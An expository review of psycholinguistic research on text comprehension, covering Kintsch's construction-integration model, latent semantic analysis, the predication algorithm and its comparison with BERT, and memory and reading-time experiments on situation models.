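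The newspaper headline "Iraqi head seeks arms" is a starker case, because other facts would have reversed the result. Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson gave the network the facts that Iraq is a country, countries have governments, governments have heads, and arms are weapons. Integration then settled on the reading in which a government wants weapons. Frank and colleagues point out that all four facts support that reading. If the network had instead been given the facts that an Iraqi is a person, a person has a body, and heads and arms are body parts, it would have settled on a head in search of limbs. Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson conceded that their facts came from goal-directed inference, not context-free association. If so, the inference had resolved the ambiguity before integration began.

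Link strengths can decide an outcome in the same way. In one of Kintsch's 1988 examples, the townspeople are amazed that all the buildings have collapsed "except the mint". MINT retrieves CANDY and MONEY, which have a link of −1 between them. Kintsch also put a link of −.5 between CANDY and BUILDING, reasoning that an ambiguous word contributes associations to both of its senses. MONEY ended with an activation of .074 and CANDY with 0. Without the extra link, the network treats CANDY and MONEY alike and can't select either sense. Frank and colleagues see no reason to believe that people negatively associate candy with buildings.

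Frank then changes the story so that the town lives by trading farm produce and the traders expect the price of herbs to crash. When the markets open, the townspeople are amazed to find that everything has collapsed except the mint. Now "mint" means the herb, and a reader can understand the sentence only if construction has retrieved HERB. As with "bank", construction must either retrieve every sense of every word or already rely on some understanding of the story.

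Frank and colleagues tested what happens to a model when its knowledge is no longer limited to a few hand-picked links. They used a different program, the Resonance model of Myers and O'Brien, which simulates how a detail from earlier in a text comes back to mind. In one of its stories, a captain leaves some unfinished inventory forms on his desk and returns much later. The model correctly brings the inventory back, but only within a narrow range of one setting. For another story, Myers and O'Brien had added two links by hand, from BUILDING to CHURCH and from BUILDING to BARN. Frank and colleagues applied the same standard to the captain's story and linked every pair of concepts at least as closely related as BUILDING and CHURCH. This linked 53 percent of all pairs, and the model no longer brought the inventory back at any setting. They expect construction-integration to cope better with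 large amounts of knowledge, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Latent semantic analysis

Kintsch saw the problem well before Frank wrote about it. In *Metaphor comprehension* (2000), he says that the early work on his model relied entirely on hand coding and had no objective way to model which knowledge a text activates. His remedy was latent semantic analysis (LSA), which derives word meanings from a large body of text.

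LSA starts by counting how often each word occurs in each of many samples of text. The version Kintsch used drew on 37,651 samples of what an American student might read between third grade and the first year of college, about 11 million words in all. The program enters the counts in a table with a row for each of the 92,409 different words and a column for each sample. Words that occur in the same samples get similar rows.

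These raw counts miss many similarities. One writer says "taxi" and another says "cab", so the two words may seldom appear together, but both appear with "driver" and "street". A mathematical technique called singular value decomposition brings out these indirect connections by compressing the table from 37,651 columns to about 300. Each word is then represented by a list of about 300 numbers, or an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how closely related the words are. It is .57 for "taxi" and "cab", .03 for "taxi" and "elephant", and .02 for an average pair of words.

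In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) reported that LSA acquired English vocabulary at a rate comparable to that of schoolchildren, even though it had no built-in knowledge of language. Kintsch regarded LSA as an incomplete model of meaning because people also learn from perception and action.

LSA gives construction-integration a simple replacement for the modeller's judgement. A word's nearest neighbours in the LSA space become the items it retrieves, and the cosines become the link strengths. Neither depends on the text at hand, so nobody can adjust them to get the desired answer.

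When Frank and colleagues tried this on the mint example, it didn't work. The cosine between "candy" and "building" is +.14, and so is the cosine between "money" and "building". LSA therefore favours neither sense and provides no negative link. "Money" is only the 25th nearest neighbour of "mint", and "candy" is the 79th. The ten nearest neighbours all relate to the place where coins are made, and the eleventh relates to the herb. If each word retrieves only the five to seven items that Kintsch supposed, the reader gets the story about the buildings right by default and never retrieves the herb sense.

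The courtroom example needs a whole proposition, SENTENCE(JUDGE, DEFENDANT). LSA can list the words near any given word, but it has no list of propositions near a given proposition, so the modeller still has to choose those by hand.

### The predication algorithm

LSA represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, so "the hunter shot the elk" and "the elk shot the hunter" have the same vector. It also gives "ran" a single vector, although the word means different things in "the horse ran" and "the colour ran". Kintsch's predication algorithm, published in full in 2001, adjusts the vector of a predicate to suit its argument.

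The idea comes from integration. Words close to the predicate form a network in which each has a positive link to the predicate and the argument and a negative link to its rivals. Activation spreads until only the words related to both remain. In practice Kintsch used a shortcut that skips the spreading of activation. For "the horse ran", Frank reports these steps:

1. Find the 20 words whose vectors are closest to "ran".
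2. Of these, keep the five closest to "horse". They are "stopped", "yell", "came", "saw" and "ran" itself.
3. Add the vectors of these five words to the vectors of "ran" and "horse". "Ran" therefore counts twice.

The sum stands for RAN(HORSE). Nobody can tell what 300 numbers mean by looking at them, so Kintsch compared the sum with the vectors of words he chose as landmarks. "Gallop" was closer to RAN(HORSE), and "dissolve" was closer to RAN(COLOR). "Gallop" served only to test the result. The words the algorithm added to "ran" have little to do with horses.

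Metaphors were a harder test for the algorithm. The cosine between "lawyer" and "shark" is −.01, so the two are unrelated in LSA. For "my lawyer is a shark", Kintsch searched the 500 nearest neighbours of "shark" for words that are also related to "lawyer". The resulting vector moved towards "viciousness" and only slightly towards "fish". He then took the first seven metaphors from a well-known experimental paper and compared each vector with a word that fitted the metaphor and a word that fitted only the literal meaning. The average cosines were .36 and .22, whereas plain addition gave .32 and .30, which hardly separates the two. The algorithm failed on "her marriage is an icebox", which was equally close to "cold" and "refrigerator" at .03, because "icebox" was too rare in LSA's training text for LSA to represent its meaning well.

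Unlike addition, predication depends on which word is the predicate. Kintsch showed this by reversing a metaphor.

| | Cosine with "scalpel" | Cosine with "axe" |
|---|---|---|
| surgeon | .29 | .05 |
| butcher | .01 | .37 |
| My surgeon is a butcher | .10 | .42 |
| My butcher is a surgeon | .25 | .26 |

Calling a surgeon a butcher moves the meaning of "surgeon" towards "axe", and calling a butcher a surgeon moves the meaning of "butcher" towards "scalpel". Both results match how people understand the statements, the first as an insult and the second as a compliment.

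The results also depend on the algorithm's settings. With 100 neighbours instead of 500, Kintsch found that "shark" did not change "lawyer" at all, and with 1,500 the lawyer became too fish-like. Frank found that one of the five words selected for this metaphor, "caught", lies almost exactly on the threshold for inclusion. Including it raises the cosine between the shark-like lawyer and "fish" from .06 to .33. Kintsch claimed that his model treats metaphors just like literal statements, but Frank points out that it uses a larger neighbourhood and an extra threshold for metaphors, so someone must first recognize that the sentence is a metaphor.

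### What predication leaves out

A person has to tell the algorithm which word is the predicate because, as Kintsch acknowledged, LSA has no means of finding it. Even then, the roles can have little effect, because common words have longer vectors, which count for more in a sum. The vector for "bird" is almost fourteen times as long as the one for "pelican", so BIRD(PELICAN) and PELICAN(BIRD) both end up close to "bird".

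Kintsch also used predication to model causal inference. If the student washed the table, the table should now be clean, and his vector for WASHED(STUDENT, TABLE) was closer to CLEAN(TABLE), with a cosine of .83, than to CLEAN(STUDENT), at .62. Frank suggested a simpler explanation. A proposition's vector is weighted towards its predicate, and "washed" is much closer to "table" (.25) than to "student" (.02). If that is the whole explanation, the vector should also be closer to the table when the student is the right answer. Frank tested this by comparing which of the two the model would infer was tired after the washing, and the cosine was .81 for the table and .66 for the student.

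The remaining examples are no better. In Kintsch's own figures for "the hunter shot the elk", the dead hunter scores .73 and the dead elk .70. For "the doctor drank the water", the model correctly rates the doctor as thirstier than the water, but when Frank tested which was refreshed, the water scored much higher. Kintsch's five other examples compare pairs such as "Sarah took the aspirin" and "Sarah found the aspirin" with "the pain went away". In all five, the model's choice matches whichever verb LSA already places closer to the verb of the outcome. For example, LSA places "took" close to "went" whether or not aspirin is mentioned.

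Frank traces these failures to a difference between words and propositions. A proposition can be true or false, and causal inference depends on that. If it is true that Sarah took the aspirin, for example, the pain will probably go away. Distance in LSA's space measures whether two words belong to the same topic, and a statement and its denial have the same topic, so the cosine between CLEAN(TABLE) and NOT(CLEAN(TABLE)) is .91. Frank therefore says that the vector for "the horse runs" means something like "horselike running". This usefully captures the verb's sense in context, but it doesn't represent a situation in which a horse runs.

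### A world small enough to know completely

Frank, Koppen, Noordman and Vonk proposed that a program should learn about situations from examples of situations. No such collection exists for the real world, so their 2003 Distributed Situation Space model learns from examples in a tiny invented world with two children, Bob and Jilly. *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation* (Frank, Koppen and colleagues, 2007) lists the 14 basic events that can happen there: the sun shines, it rains, the two children play soccer or hide-and-seek, and each child can be outside, play a computer game, play with the dog, be tired, or win.

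In this microworld, nobody plays soccer indoors or a computer game outdoors. Nobody wins without a game, and a tired child is less likely to win the next one. The modellers wrote a sequence of 250 example situations that follow these rules, rather than giving the program the rules themselves. Each situation is a list of 14 ones and zeros that records which events are happening. A learning procedure called a self-organizing map then worked through the examples.

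The map is a grid of 150 cells. After training, each event has a value between 0 and 1 in every cell, so it forms a patch on the map. These values are also the coordinates of a point in a 150-dimensional space, and every situation in the microworld has such a point. The patch for soccer lies inside the patches for Bob being outside and Jilly being outside. The patches for soccer and hide-and-seek don't overlap, because the children can't play both at once.

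The overlap between two patches gives a probability. If µᵢ(*p*) is the value of event *p* in cell *i*, the model's belief in *p* given *q* is

τ(*p* | *q*) = Σ µᵢ(*p*) µᵢ(*q*) / Σ µᵢ(*q*)

On a map with only four cells, OUTSIDE might have the values 1, 1, .5, 0 and SOCCER the values 1, .5, 0, 0. The products of the two values in each cell add up to 1.5. Dividing this by the sum of the SOCCER values, also 1.5, gives a belief of 1 that the children are outside, given that they are playing soccer. Dividing it by the sum of the OUTSIDE values, 2.5, gives a belief of .6 that they are playing soccer, given that they are outside.

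Subtracting each value from 1 gives the negation, so NOT OUTSIDE has the values 0, 0, .5, 1. Given NOT OUTSIDE, the belief in OUTSIDE is .25 / 1.5, or about .17, and the belief in SOCCER is 0. The belief in OUTSIDE would also be 0 if the values were true probabilities, but they are only approximations. Still, a statement and its negation are nearly opposite here, whereas they are almost the same in LSA's space.

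The model's representation of a situation already includes the relevant knowledge, so the model does not have to retrieve, for example, the fact that people play soccer outside. In this model, inference consists of making an incomplete description more definite. In construction-integration, by contrast, a situation model is a set of propositions with some knowledge added.

Frank and colleagues follow this through a four-step story in which Bob and Jilly are outside, they play together, one of them wins, and they are not tired. "They play together" could mean any of four activities. Because the children are outside, the model rates soccer as more likely and computer games as less likely. After the step in which somebody wins, it revises the earlier step to make playing with the dog less likely, since that activity has no winner. A second table of 150 by 150 numbers, learned from the same 250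 examples, records which situations tend to follow which. The model keeps adjusting the story until the changes become small, and the time this takes represents reading time.

The settings stay the same for every story, so a pattern across many stories is evidence about the model. For example, the model processes coherent stories faster, as people do.

The model's knowledge is still handmade, but the modellers fixed it before they chose any story, so they could not build in the answer to a particular one. But it can only read stories about Bob and Jilly's games. Frank and colleagues reply that construction-integration doesn't read natural text either. A node labelled SEND(JUDGE, DEFENDANT, PRISON) means something to us because we know about courts, while the program has only a node with a few links. Frank and colleagues also leave open whether their own approach can be scaled up. The 14 events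 have no internal parts, so the model has no representation of Bob apart from the events he takes part in. Adding a third child would require new events, new examples and a newly trained map.

Frank (2005), in *Sentence Comprehension Without Propositional Structure*, connects the model to language. He trained small neural networks to turn sentences such as "Bob is tired and plays soccer" into the corresponding points in the situation space, using 290 of the 328 sentences of a 15-word language. The networks did better than chance even on sentences they had not seen, although scores on the test sentences averaged only about .3, where 1 would be perfect. Sentences tended to produce similar internal patterns in the networks when they described similar situations or had similar wording. Similarity between their propositions mattered least. The networks got from words to a situation without building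 a textbase in Kintsch's sense, but Frank expects propositions to be more useful in a richer world.

### Predication and BERT

In 2024 the journal *Discourse Processes* published a special issue in Kintsch's honour. In it, a researcher who had worked under him compares predication with BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, and suggests that BERT is in effect a stack of predication layers.

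BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network in which every word in a passage can influence every other. It learns by guessing words that its trainers have hidden. Each word starts with a vector that is the same in every context. A step called self-attention then scores how relevant each of the other words is to it and adds their vectors to its own in proportion to the scores. Each later layer repeats this step on the previous layer's output.

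Both methods learn from text, without a modeller writing down what words mean. Both start with a context-free vector for each word and adjust it with a weighted sum in which more relevant vectors count for more. The comparison found no sign that machine-learning researchers had read Kintsch, and attributes the likeness to people working on the same problem. If so, Kintsch made a good diagnosis in saying that a single vector per word is not enough and that context has to modify it.

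According to the comparison, the two methods also add up different vectors. For "the horse ran", BERT mixes the vectors of the words in the sentence, while predication brings in words from outside it, such as "stopped" and "came". A more important difference seems to be how they measure relevance. Predication uses the cosine, which is fixed before the sentence is read. BERT learns how to score relevance separately for each layer, so the scores can depend on grammar and word order as well as on topic. Running predication several times would apply the same rule each time.

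This may be why BERT picks up relations that someone had to supply to Kintsch's algorithm. *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) examined which words BERT's vectors reflect. A pronoun's vector reflected the noun it refers to more than it reflected other nouns, and a sentence's vector reflected the main verb more than any other content word. The vectors contain information that is lost when LSA vectors are summed, though they don't explicitly represent who sent whom to prison.

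Cosines between BERT vectors are also harder to interpret than cosines between LSA vectors. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, found that a sentence's position noticeably affects the vectors of the words in it, although the position has nothing to do with the words' meanings. This distorts the similarities between words.

In 2008 Frank and colleagues argued that no method could extract causal knowledge from a body of text, because knowledge of the world doesn't follow from knowledge of words. Their evidence came from LSA, predication, and a similar method called HAL, all of which build a sentence's meaning out of word vectors by a fixed procedure. This evidence can't settle what a system learns when it has to predict text, because learning that washing makes tables clean will sometimes help it guess the next word.

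Researchers who build on construction-integration have begun to use language models as a source of knowledge. Corlatescu, Watanabe and colleagues did this in the Automated Model of Comprehension, a program descended from Kintsch's model and one other. Version 3.0 used a transformer's context-dependent vectors to build the network of concepts. *The automated model of comprehension version 4.0* (2024) used ChatGPT to put the text in context. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) also models its artificial students on Kintsch's theory, but its program scores each possible answer against what the student remembers and misunderstands, rather than having a language model write the answers, so that a researcher can check why the student chose one.

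Using a transformer this way solves the problem of hand-picked knowledge, but it changes the theory, because Kintsch's construction phase ignored context and a transformer uses context from its first layer.

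## Memory experiments on what readers keep of a text

Psychologists have studied whether people store the situation a text describes, as well as the text itself, by looking at what readers remember, especially what they falsely remember reading.

### Turtles on a log

In 1972, a decade before van Dijk and Kintsch introduced the term "situation model", the psychologists Bransford, Barclay and Franks had people listen to sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." In a later recognition test, these people often believed they had heard the sentence with "beneath it" instead of "beneath them". People who had heard a version with the turtles beside the log rarely confused the two endings.

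Zwaan and Radvansky point out that neither the wording nor the propositions can explain the difference. In both cases one pronoun changes, and with it one argument, so that BENEATH(FISH, TURTLES) becomes BENEATH(FISH, LOG). The cases differ only in the layout of the scene. A fish that swims beneath turtles on a log also swims beneath the log, but a fish that swims beneath turtles beside a log does not. People confused the sentences that described the same scene.

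The turtle result doesn't show when listeners worked the scene out, or whether people ordinarily build such layouts. Listeners might have stored only the propositions and thought about where the log was when the test sentence came up. Jahn (2004) ran four experiments with the same method. In the first, he reproduced the result only when the text signalled that the spatial relations mattered for what caused what. In the other three, he gave people a task that indirectly made them consider this, and they built spatial models of both spoken and written texts, more reliably when the material was easier to take in. In 2025 Rachev ran a Bulgarian version and found no significant difference of the kind Bransford and colleagues had reported, though the replication database that lists it classes the outcome as uninformative. The turtle result therefore seems to show that people can build a spatial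 layout and do so when it matters, but not that they generally picture every sentence.

Parra, Antes and Radvansky (2024), in *Event Cognition and Holistic versus Fragmented Remembering and Forgetting*, used a design that doesn't depend on picturing a layout. They had 123 students study sentences like "The welcome mat is in the museum." Some pairs of sentences put two objects in one place, which makes one situation, and others put one object in two places, which makes two. In both kinds of pair the two propositions share an argument, so the textbases are equally connected. Students were later given an object or place and had to pick its match from six options. They got 52 percent right for pairs that made one situation and 48 percent for pairs that made two, a small but statistically significant difference.

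### Measuring the three levels separately

The turtle sentences don't show how much of each level a reader keeps, or for how long. Susan Zimny measured both in her doctoral research at Colorado in 1987, and Kintsch and colleagues used her data as the main test of their theory of sentence memory.

Zimny wrote 18 texts of 150 to 200 words. Each described a familiar sequence of events, such as Nick going to the movies, based on published norms for what people expect to happen. She added some details that are not part of the usual sequence, such as a girlfriend's dress with pink polka dots. Different groups of readers took a recognition test right after reading, 40 minutes later, two days later or four days later, answering "yes" to sentences they thought they had seen before.

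A researcher can't inspect a reader's textbase, but she can write test sentences that match the text at some levels and not at others:

| Test sentence | Surface code | Textbase | Situation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old sentence, word for word | same | same | same |
| Paraphrase, with one word or the word order changed | different | same | same |
| Inference that readers reliably draw | different | different | same |
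| New sentence that suits the topic | different | different | different |

A fifth kind of sentence had nothing to do with the text. Because some sentences are more memorable than others, Zimny wrote three versions of each text, so that the same test sentence could be old for one reader, a paraphrase for another and an inference for a third.

The percentages of "yes" answers are hard to compare because people's standards change. Zimny's readers were strict right after reading, but four days later they said yes on much weaker evidence. Kintsch and colleagues therefore converted the percentages to d′, a measure from signal detection theory that separates how well people can tell two kinds of sentence apart from how readily they say yes. Each percentage is converted to a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, and d′ is the distance between two positions. Suppose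 readers say yes to 84 percent of old sentences and 16 percent of unrelated ones. The positions are +1 and −1, so d′ is 2. If the same readers become more lenient and say yes to 93 and 31 percent, the positions are about +1.5 and −0.5, and d′ is still about 2.

Researchers estimate the strength of each level by subtraction. Old sentences and paraphrases differ only in wording, so the difference between their d′ values estimates the strength of the surface code. The difference between paraphrases and inferences estimates the strength of the textbase, because the text states the meaning of the paraphrases but not of the inferences. The difference between inferences and new sentences that fit the topic estimates the strength of the situation model. The method assumes that the three levels add up to a single sense of familiarity. If remembering the wording also made people more confident about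 the meaning, for example, the subtraction would assign part of the effect to the wrong level.

Zimny's readers showed memory for the surface code only on the immediate test. Their memory for the textbase was quite strong at first and faded, but was still above zero after four days. Their memory for the situation model stayed at the same high level throughout.

Kintsch and colleagues warn against generalizing these rates. In other settings, they note, people often remember wording for a long time and also forget situations, so forgetting depends on the material and the task. But the same order of forgetting has appeared over a much longer period. According to Parra and colleagues, Fisher and Radvansky (2018) tested people's memory for stories immediately and at delays of up to 12 weeks. Readers soon forgot the wording. They forgot the textbase more slowly, with a large drop after a week,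 and forgot little of the situation model over the 12 weeks.

Parra and colleagues tested 85 students on novels, among them *1984* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, that they had read between about two months and 13 years earlier. The students chose the right object, person, place or activity from six options 35 percent of the time, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing, and their accuracy did not reliably decline with delay. They did better on events with many causal connections to the rest of the plot (42 percent) than on events with few (34 percent). Since each student took the test only once, the study can't show how much any of them had forgotten in the first weeks after reading.

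### Simulating the memory test

Kintsch and colleagues tried to reproduce Zimny's results with construction-integration. They simulated someone reading the opening of the movie story, in which Nick decides to go to the movies and looks at the newspaper to see what is playing. The network's 38-by-38 connectivity matrix links the word groups of the text, the grammatical chunks they form, the propositions, and the elements of a going-to-the-movies script, which serves as the situation model. Nick appears as a word, as an argument in the propositions, and as the moviegoer in the script. Kintsch and colleagues say we needn't think of these as three separate objects in memory, since one Nick stands in different relations at each level.

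Link strengths depend on distance. In the surface code and the textbase, each item has a link of 5 to itself, 3 to items one step away, and 0 to everything further away. In the script, the strengths are 4, 3, 2 and 1 for items zero, one, two and three steps away. A link of 4 ties a word to its proposition, and a proposition to its place in the script. Every item starts with an activation of 1/38, and the network settles after seven cycles. The situation model ends up with the highest activation because it has the most links.

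The researchers then give the program a test sentence. If any part of the sentence is missing from the network, the researchers add it, link it by the same rules, and let activation spread again. The sentence's familiarity is the sum of the activations of its items, multiplied by 1000 for convenience. Adding up the items of each level separately shows how much each level contributes to the familiarity.

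| Test sentence | Surface code | Textbase | Situation model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: "He looked at the newspaper" | 80 | 127 | 140 | 347 |
| Paraphrase: "Nick studied the newspaper" | 35 | 126 | 139 | 300 |
| Inference: "Nick wanted to see a film" | 13 | 56 | 187 | 256 |
| Inference: "Nick bought the newspaper" | 35 | 90 | 103 | 228 |
| New: "Nick went swimming" | 24 | 84 | 45 | 153 |

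The totals are in the right order. The paraphrase scores 47 points lower than the old sentence, and 45 of those points are in the surface code, as expected if a paraphrase changes only the wording. The sentence about wanting to see a film ranks above the swimming sentence only because of the situation model. On surface code and textbase alone, it has 69 points and the swimming sentence has 108, because "Nick went swimming" is short and Nick is very active in the textbase.

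The order also depends on summing the activations. Kintsch and colleagues couldn't decide whether a sum or an average was the better measure, and knew of no experiment that would settle it. A sum favours long sentences, and the film sentence has 15 items while the swimming sentence has 9. Both average about 17 per item, so by that measure the plausible inference would seem no more familiar than the false sentence.

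To simulate forgetting, Kintsch and colleagues weakened the links. For the 40-minute test, they lowered the strengths in the surface code and textbase from 5 and 3 to 4 and 2. For the four-day test, they set every surface link to 0 and the textbase links to 3 and 1, and left the script unchanged. They used four more parameters to convert familiarity into a percentage of "yes" answers: a threshold for each of the three delays and a scaling factor. The resulting curves are very close to Zimny's.

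But the simulation doesn't explain why the situation model lasts. Kintsch and colleagues kept the situation model's links intact because Zimny's readers had kept their situation models. They found the original link strengths by what they call an unsystematic trial-and-error procedure, and the fit depended heavily on some of them. When the surface code and textbase had the same far-reaching links as the script, the simulation no longer fit the data.

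Kintsch and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has many parameters whose exact values the data probably don't determine, and that it isn't obvious whether it fits well because of its principles or because of decisions they made in building it. They also compared a handful of example sentences with averages over many texts, and the choice of example matters. Of the three old phrases in the Nick text, "Nick decided to go to the movies" has 124 percent of the average activation and "to see what was playing" has 72 percent. Inferences vary even more. Readers can be surer that Nick wore pants than that he bought the newspaper, yet the pants sentence would score no higher than the swimming sentence. Kintsch and colleagues think this is correct, because people wouldn't recognize the pants sentence either.

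The simulation also leaves out most of what was new in the 1988 theory. Apart from the title of the script, the network contains no knowledge retrieved in response to the text, and no wrong readings for integration to remove. A good fit therefore supports the three levels and the idea that a sentence feels familiar when it has many links to what one remembers, but it is little evidence of how the reader arrived at the right interpretation.

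### Novices and programmers

Kintsch and colleagues used the way activation builds up in their simulation to make a prediction that needed no further fitting. "Nick bought the newspaper" gets 87 percent of its final activation in the first cycle, because it shares two words with the text. "Nick wanted to see a film" gets only 68 percent in that cycle and takes 13 cycles to reach its full value. Inferences that resemble the text should therefore be strong at once and improve little, while inferences that rest on the situation model should start weak and grow. By the same reasoning, people who lack a situation model should accept an inference quickly or not at all.

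Schmalhofer, Boschert and Kuhn had already collected suitable data from 39 participants, who studied short texts about the programming language LISP, which none of them knew. Half had never programmed. The other half knew another language, Pascal, and so presumably understood that a function takes an input and returns an output. One text introduced a function called FIRST, which extracts the first part of a compound expression. Participants then judged whether sentences were true. A tone sounded every 1.5 seconds, and they had to answer at each tone, starting before the sentence appeared. The last answer had no time limit.

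Novices and programmers did equally well on sentences taken from the text. Both groups started near 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, and rose to 93 and 94 percent. They responded differently to true sentences that the text implied but didn't state, such as "A single S-term is produced by the function FIRST" (an S-term is a LISP expression). Novices tended to accept such sentences at first, much as they accepted sentences from the text, and then grew less sure. Programmers accepted them more often as time went on and ended higher than the novices. The evidence is modest, because the groups didn't differ reliably when averaged over time, and the difference in how their answers changed was significant only at the 5 percent level.

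To simulate the novices, Kintsch and colleagues used the link strengths from the Nick simulation but set those in the situation model to 0. The simulation then gave similar results for both groups on old sentences. For inferences, the simulated novices' activation rose faster than the programmers' but to a lower level. This matches the data only in its general pattern, since the real novices' acceptance went down. Part of the programmers' slow rise also comes from an added assumption that readers take in a sentence a few words at a time but can't place a new element in the situation model until the sentence ends. Still, the same numbers produced a sensible result with different people, a different kind of text and a different task, which Kintsch and colleagues had no particular reason to expect.

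An earlier study, Schmalhofer and Glavanov's (1986) *Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual*, reached a different result about speed. In the second of its three experiments, 64 students who knew no LISP had nine minutes with part of a manual. Half expected to write a summary, and half expected to write and check LISP expressions. The test sentences followed the same logic as Zimny's. For example, the manual's "PSY100 is a legal atom, that concludes with a number" (an atom is LISP's simplest kind of data) might be replaced by a paraphrase, by a different but true sentence saying that PSY100 begins with a letter, or by a false one calling PSY.100 a legal atom.

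| What readers prepared for | Surface code (d′) | Textbase (d′) | Situation model (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a summary | −0.10 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| Programming | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

The two groups did equally well overall, but each did better on a different level. This is good evidence that the textbase and situation model are separate, because a reader who merely paid more attention should have improved on both. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the table, however, because of a third experiment in which readers did 15 minutes of unrelated work before the test. By then they remembered almost none of the wording, and the groups no longer differed reliably on the textbase, although the programming group still did better on the situation model.

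That third experiment also measured speed, by having people answer repeatedly, each time a tone sounded. Schmalhofer and Glavanov estimated that situational information began to affect people's answers about 0.7 seconds after a sentence appeared, and the textbase only after about 1.8 seconds. The 1990 model has the opposite order, with the situation model contributing late. Schmalhofer and Glavanov's result fits Lynne Reder's proposal that people first judge whether a sentence is plausible and search their memory for it only if they have to. Kintsch and colleagues rejected that order, partly because Ratcliff and McKoon had found that surface similarity matters most at the start. But the two LISP studies measured different things, since people used the situation model to reject a false sentence in 1986 and to accept a true one they had never read in 1990. Noticing that a sentence is false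 may be quicker than working out that a new one is true, but neither experiment tests this.

### Remembering the text but not the town

In Zimny's experiment, readers remembered the situation after forgetting much of the text. Readers can also remember a text but not the situation it describes. For *Propositional and situational representations of text*, Perrig and Kintsch (1985) wrote two descriptions of a fictitious town that contained the same information. The survey version described the layout in geographic terms, as a map would, and the route version gave directions for driving through the town. Participants recalled the text and then judged statements about the town, some taken from the text and others that followed from it.

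In the first experiment, people recalled the descriptions quite well but were poor at inferring spatial relations the text had not stated. This is possible with a textbase, because a reader can store that the church is north of the bank and the school is north of the church without noticing that the school is north of the bank.

When Perrig and Kintsch simplified the texts for a second experiment, people could make the inferences. They did best when the question took the same form as the version they had read, so someone who had read driving directions was better at questions about driving than at questions about the map. Perrig and Kintsch concluded that free recall draws on the textbase, and that inferences need a situation model, which may be a mental map or a procedure for getting around. The kind a reader built depended on the text and the reader's own preferences.

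Together, the town experiments and Zimny's results are hard to explain by a single kind of memory that varies only in strength. Readers of the harder town descriptions had a good textbase but a poor situation model, while Zimny's readers had the reverse after four days. The town experiments also show that a good summary proves little about whether someone has understood a description.

Layouts don't always help memory, however. In another of Parra and colleagues' experiments, 55 students read short descriptions of where four things stood in relation to each other. Some descriptions fitted only one layout and others fitted two. The researchers expected students to remember the single-layout descriptions better, since one situation model is enough to represent each of them. The students scored slightly worse on them, 23 percent against 26 percent, where chance was 17 percent. They only had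 to identify which things had belonged together, which a reader can do without knowing where any of them stood.

### Knowing which model to expect

In all of these experiments, the researcher has to know in advance what situation the reader should have in mind. There are methods for analysing a sentence's grammar and writing out its propositions, but none for working out a reader's situation model. Kintsch and colleagues write that for most texts they have no clear idea what model a reader would build. This is why Zimny used scripts and Perrig and Kintsch used a town. Kintsch and colleagues also didn't know how to represent a mental map in their network, so they simulated the moviegoer text but not the town.

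Scripts make the analysis possible, but they blur the distinction between a situation model and a schema. Suppose that after four days a reader has forgotten everything except that Nick went to the movies. She will still say yes to "Nick wanted to see a film", because people who go to the movies generally do. Her answer would count towards the strength of the situation model, though nearly all of it comes from general knowledge she had before reading the story. William Fisher (2025) writes in *Scrambled Narratives and Changes in Memory Composition Over Time* that people usually lose the details of a particular episode sooner than the schematic ones. The flat line in Zimny's data may partly reflect the durability of the script.

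The LISP manual is less open to this objection, because beginners have no script for atoms. They could know only from the manual whether PSY.100 is legal, and they mistook such sentences for old ones only about 16 percent of the time. A reader might also have rejected PSY.100 because the string looked unfamiliar, although memory for wording was weak in these experiments. But the longest delay was about a quarter of an hour, so the experiments don't show whether a situation model without a script would last for four days.

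## Reading experiments on building and updating the model

A memory test can't show when a reader worked something out, because it comes after the reading. For example, when people recalled sentences like "Norm pounded a nail into the plywood wall," they often added the instrument, here a hammer. Paris and Lindauer (1976) concluded that readers supply the instrument as they read, but Corbett and Dosher (1978) showed that people had added it while recalling. To find out how readers build a situation model, researchers need to take measurements during reading.

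### What the measures can show

In the simplest method, readers press a key for each new sentence, and the experimenter records how long they take. If they take longer over a sentence in one version of a story than over the same sentence in another, something in the earlier text must have made it harder. Eye tracking gives a finer record because it shows which word they slowed down at. Traxler, Bybee and Pickering used it to show that readers begin looking for a causal link as soon as they reach the word "because".

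Researchers can also interrupt the text with a single word, called a probe, and time the reader's response. The reader may have to say whether the word occurred in the story, decide whether it is a real word, or read it aloud. People respond faster when the word, or something related to it, is already active in their minds. By presenting the probe earlier or later, researchers can track when an idea becomes active and when it fades.

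Both methods have limits. A long reading time shows that a sentence took extra work, but not what the work was. Asking whether a word occurred in the story makes the reader consult her memory of it, so her answer may reflect a search that the question caused. This is less of a problem when the reader decides whether a string of letters is a word, because she doesn't have to think about the story to do that.

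### Candy, money and the mint

If construction ignores context and integration then applies it, both senses of an ambiguous word should be active for a moment, even when the story fits only one. In Kintsch's sentence about the town where every building except the mint has collapsed, "candy" should come to mind along with "money" and then fade.

Till, Mross and Kintsch (1988), in *Time course of priming for associate and inference words in a discourse context*, tested this prediction in three experiments. Participants read texts that flashed on a screen in rapid succession. After an ambiguous word, a string of letters appeared, and participants decided whether it was a word. Some of the test words were associates of one of the ambiguous word's senses, some were inferences that the text suggested, and some were unrelated. For the mint sentence, "earthquake" would be a suitable inference. The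 researchers varied the delay between the ambiguous word and the test word. The table shows the pattern of results, using the mint sentence as an example.

| Test word | After 200–400 milliseconds | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Associate of the fitting sense ("money") | faster than unrelated words | faster than "candy" |
| Associate of the other sense ("candy") | faster than unrelated words | slower than "money" |
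| Inference ("earthquake") | no faster than unrelated words | faster than unrelated words, at 1,000 and 1,500 milliseconds |

"Candy" had an advantage and then lost it, as the two phases predict. If context decided which meanings come to mind at all, "candy" should never have had an advantage.

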